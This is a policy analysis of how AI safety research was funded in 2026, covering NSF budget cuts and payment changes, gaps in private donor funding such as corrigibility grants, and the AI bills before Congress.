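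Congress had not cut the budget nearly that much. It rejected the president's proposed cuts for fiscal 2026 and gave NSF $8.75 billion, according to George Mason University. For 2027 the president asked for about $4 billion and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026), a longtime advocate for the agency concludes that its standing in the executive branch collapsed while the appropriations committees kept defending it.

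Part of the fall comes from a change in how NSF pays. It used to pay for many grants in yearly installments and now mostly pays the full amount at the start, according to 文 (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Nature. Suppose a program has $6 million a year and normally starts ten three-year grants a year, each worth $600,000. Each year it pays $200,000 to each of 30 grants, ten new and 20 from the previous two years. If it switches to paying new grants in full, the 20 older ones still take $4 million in the first year, leaving enough for only three new grants.

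That shortage should pass within a few years, once the program finishes paying for the old grants. NSF has made it worse in the short run by also paying off some older grants early. The few researchers who get new awards do benefit, because their money no longer depends on next year's budget.

The other, more worrying part of the explanation is that NSF held back $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), which cites The New York Times. A spokesperson said the agency had moved the money to invest in its own priorities. Two people told the Times that the administration wanted to spend it on areas such as AI and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*. NSF doesn't have to return the money this year.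 AI researchers could therefore eventually gain from the delay, though safety researchers may not, since none of the first five X-Labs topics was about AI safety.

NSF has already cut hundreds of program budgets by up to 30 percent, partly to pay for X-Labs. Congress passed a 2026 budget with no money for X-Labs, according to Eos' *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets* (2026). The directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences suffered most. By August it had made only 84 new awards, about 11 percent of its usual number, and none in economics. Tom Dietterich had wanted this directorate to fund AI safety jointly with CISE.

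The agency also lacks a permanent leader. Its last director resigned in April 2025, and Brian Stone has done the job since. He plans to leave at the end of 2026, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote*. On November 18 a Senate committee dropped a planned vote on the president's nominee, James O'Neill, after its Republican chairman questioned his fitness. FedScoop's *Senate panel drops vote on Trump’s pick to head National Science Foundation* reports that the White House has not withdrawn the nomination. The administration also removed the National Science Board in the spring, so the body that wrote the 2026 recommendations on merit review can no longer press for them.

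The news was better in August, when NSF issued a dozen new calls for proposals worth $1.5 billion, separate from the $1.5 billion for X-Labs. Applicants can ask for up to five years of support if the science justifies it, and NSF will use some of the calls to test different review methods and grant lengths (Jamison 2026, *NSF Unveils $1.5B in New Funding Opportunities for Science, Engineering Research*). Longer grants would suit slow theoretical work, and the tests could answer some of the questions about how well review handles unusual proposals. But an NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the money depends on what Congress provides (*NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*). After 2026, applicants also can't be sure that NSF will spend what Congress provides.

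### What private donors leave unpaid

The five largest private funders account for almost nine-tenths of the money on Manifund's list for 2026. Manifund lists no general application route for any of them, and they mostly look for projects themselves. Coefficient does invite applications for training programs and from people who want to start organizations, but one of its grantmakers writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the team had to close another call because it lacked the staff. The grantmaker also describes many critical gaps for which nobody had sent a good application.

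NSF could help here even if it added little money. Professors unknown to donors can send it proposals, and it has program officers and thousands of reviewers to read them. But it has lost about a third of its staff, so, like Coefficient, it is short-staffed.

Smaller donors with open calls turn away work that their own reviewers like. In 2026 a new program called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 projects. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects did not get a grant from the program. Funding them at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost roughly $1.8 million, a tiny amount compared with Coefficient's budget. Some of them may have found money elsewhere.

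Private donors fund theoretical work. Coefficient gave $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation, while NSF tries to decide on proposals within six months. Another group, ILIAD, supports foundational alignment research, including work by people outside universities.

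The off-switch problem has its own private fund. The Corrigibility Research Fund planned to give at least $200,000 in 2026 for work on corrigibility, which is an AI system's tendency to accept correction and shutdown. Its first round awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each. The professor's $750,000 proposal on correcting an AI system's goals was for more than three times the minimum the fund planned to give that year.

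Donors are willing to fund theoretical work on future systems. A theorist willing to join an organization like Resolution may have better prospects in 2026 than ever before. Theorists who want to stay at a university, work on unfashionable ideas and train students have fewer funding options, and NSF designed its ordinary grants for them.

The clearest gap in private funding is for long projects. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowships, and the ARIA and Schmidt Sciences call offered at most two years of funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered steady, long-term support for a growing field one of the things philanthropy does best, and thought interested government funders seemed to "operate under heavy constraints". Ten years later its successor is making faster decisions because very powerful AI might arrive within a few years. One of its teams plans specifically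 for that case, while its other teams prepare for a range of dates.

If powerful AI does arrive that soon, a doctoral student who starts in 2027 may finish too late to help. But if it takes 15 years, the field will be short of researchers unless someone trains them in the meantime. Donors are concentrating on the early scenario, so public money would add more by preparing for the later one.

Private support can also disappear. The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years made small grants to independent researchers, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and then closed. Another foundation announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money does not seem to have materialized. Coefficient alone accounted for about 70 percent of Manifund's 2025 total, so a change in its priorities would hurt almost everyone in the field.

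New donors have been slow to appear. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a researcher testing the safety of that company's models might prefer a sponsor with no financial interest in the results. Coefficient has tried to avoid this problem by donating its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity. NSF holds no such shares, but its grantees face political risk.

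### Research money in the bills before Congress

The three main AI safety bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, are about regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them as similar in structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A regulator that needed better tests might pay people to invent them, but that is different from a program of research grants.

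Research funding is in a separate package. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. One of its four parts dealt with research, development and international cooperation (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to a different committee from the research provisions.

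The House Science Committee approved its share of the AI bills in July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, though Obernolte said a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December.

Even if a research bill passes, it might not fund any grants. Congress usually authorizes a program in one law and provides the money in another, and it often provides less than it authorized. Widder complains that earlier laws gave NSF many obligations but no money to meet them. The 2027 spending bills therefore matter more to safety researchers than the AI bills do.

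Congress has not finished those either. A temporary law keeps the government running until December 11, 2026. According to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), it also blocks a White House plan to give political officials a larger role in reviewing federal grants, and senators from both parties are discussing ways to protect scientific review after the law expires.
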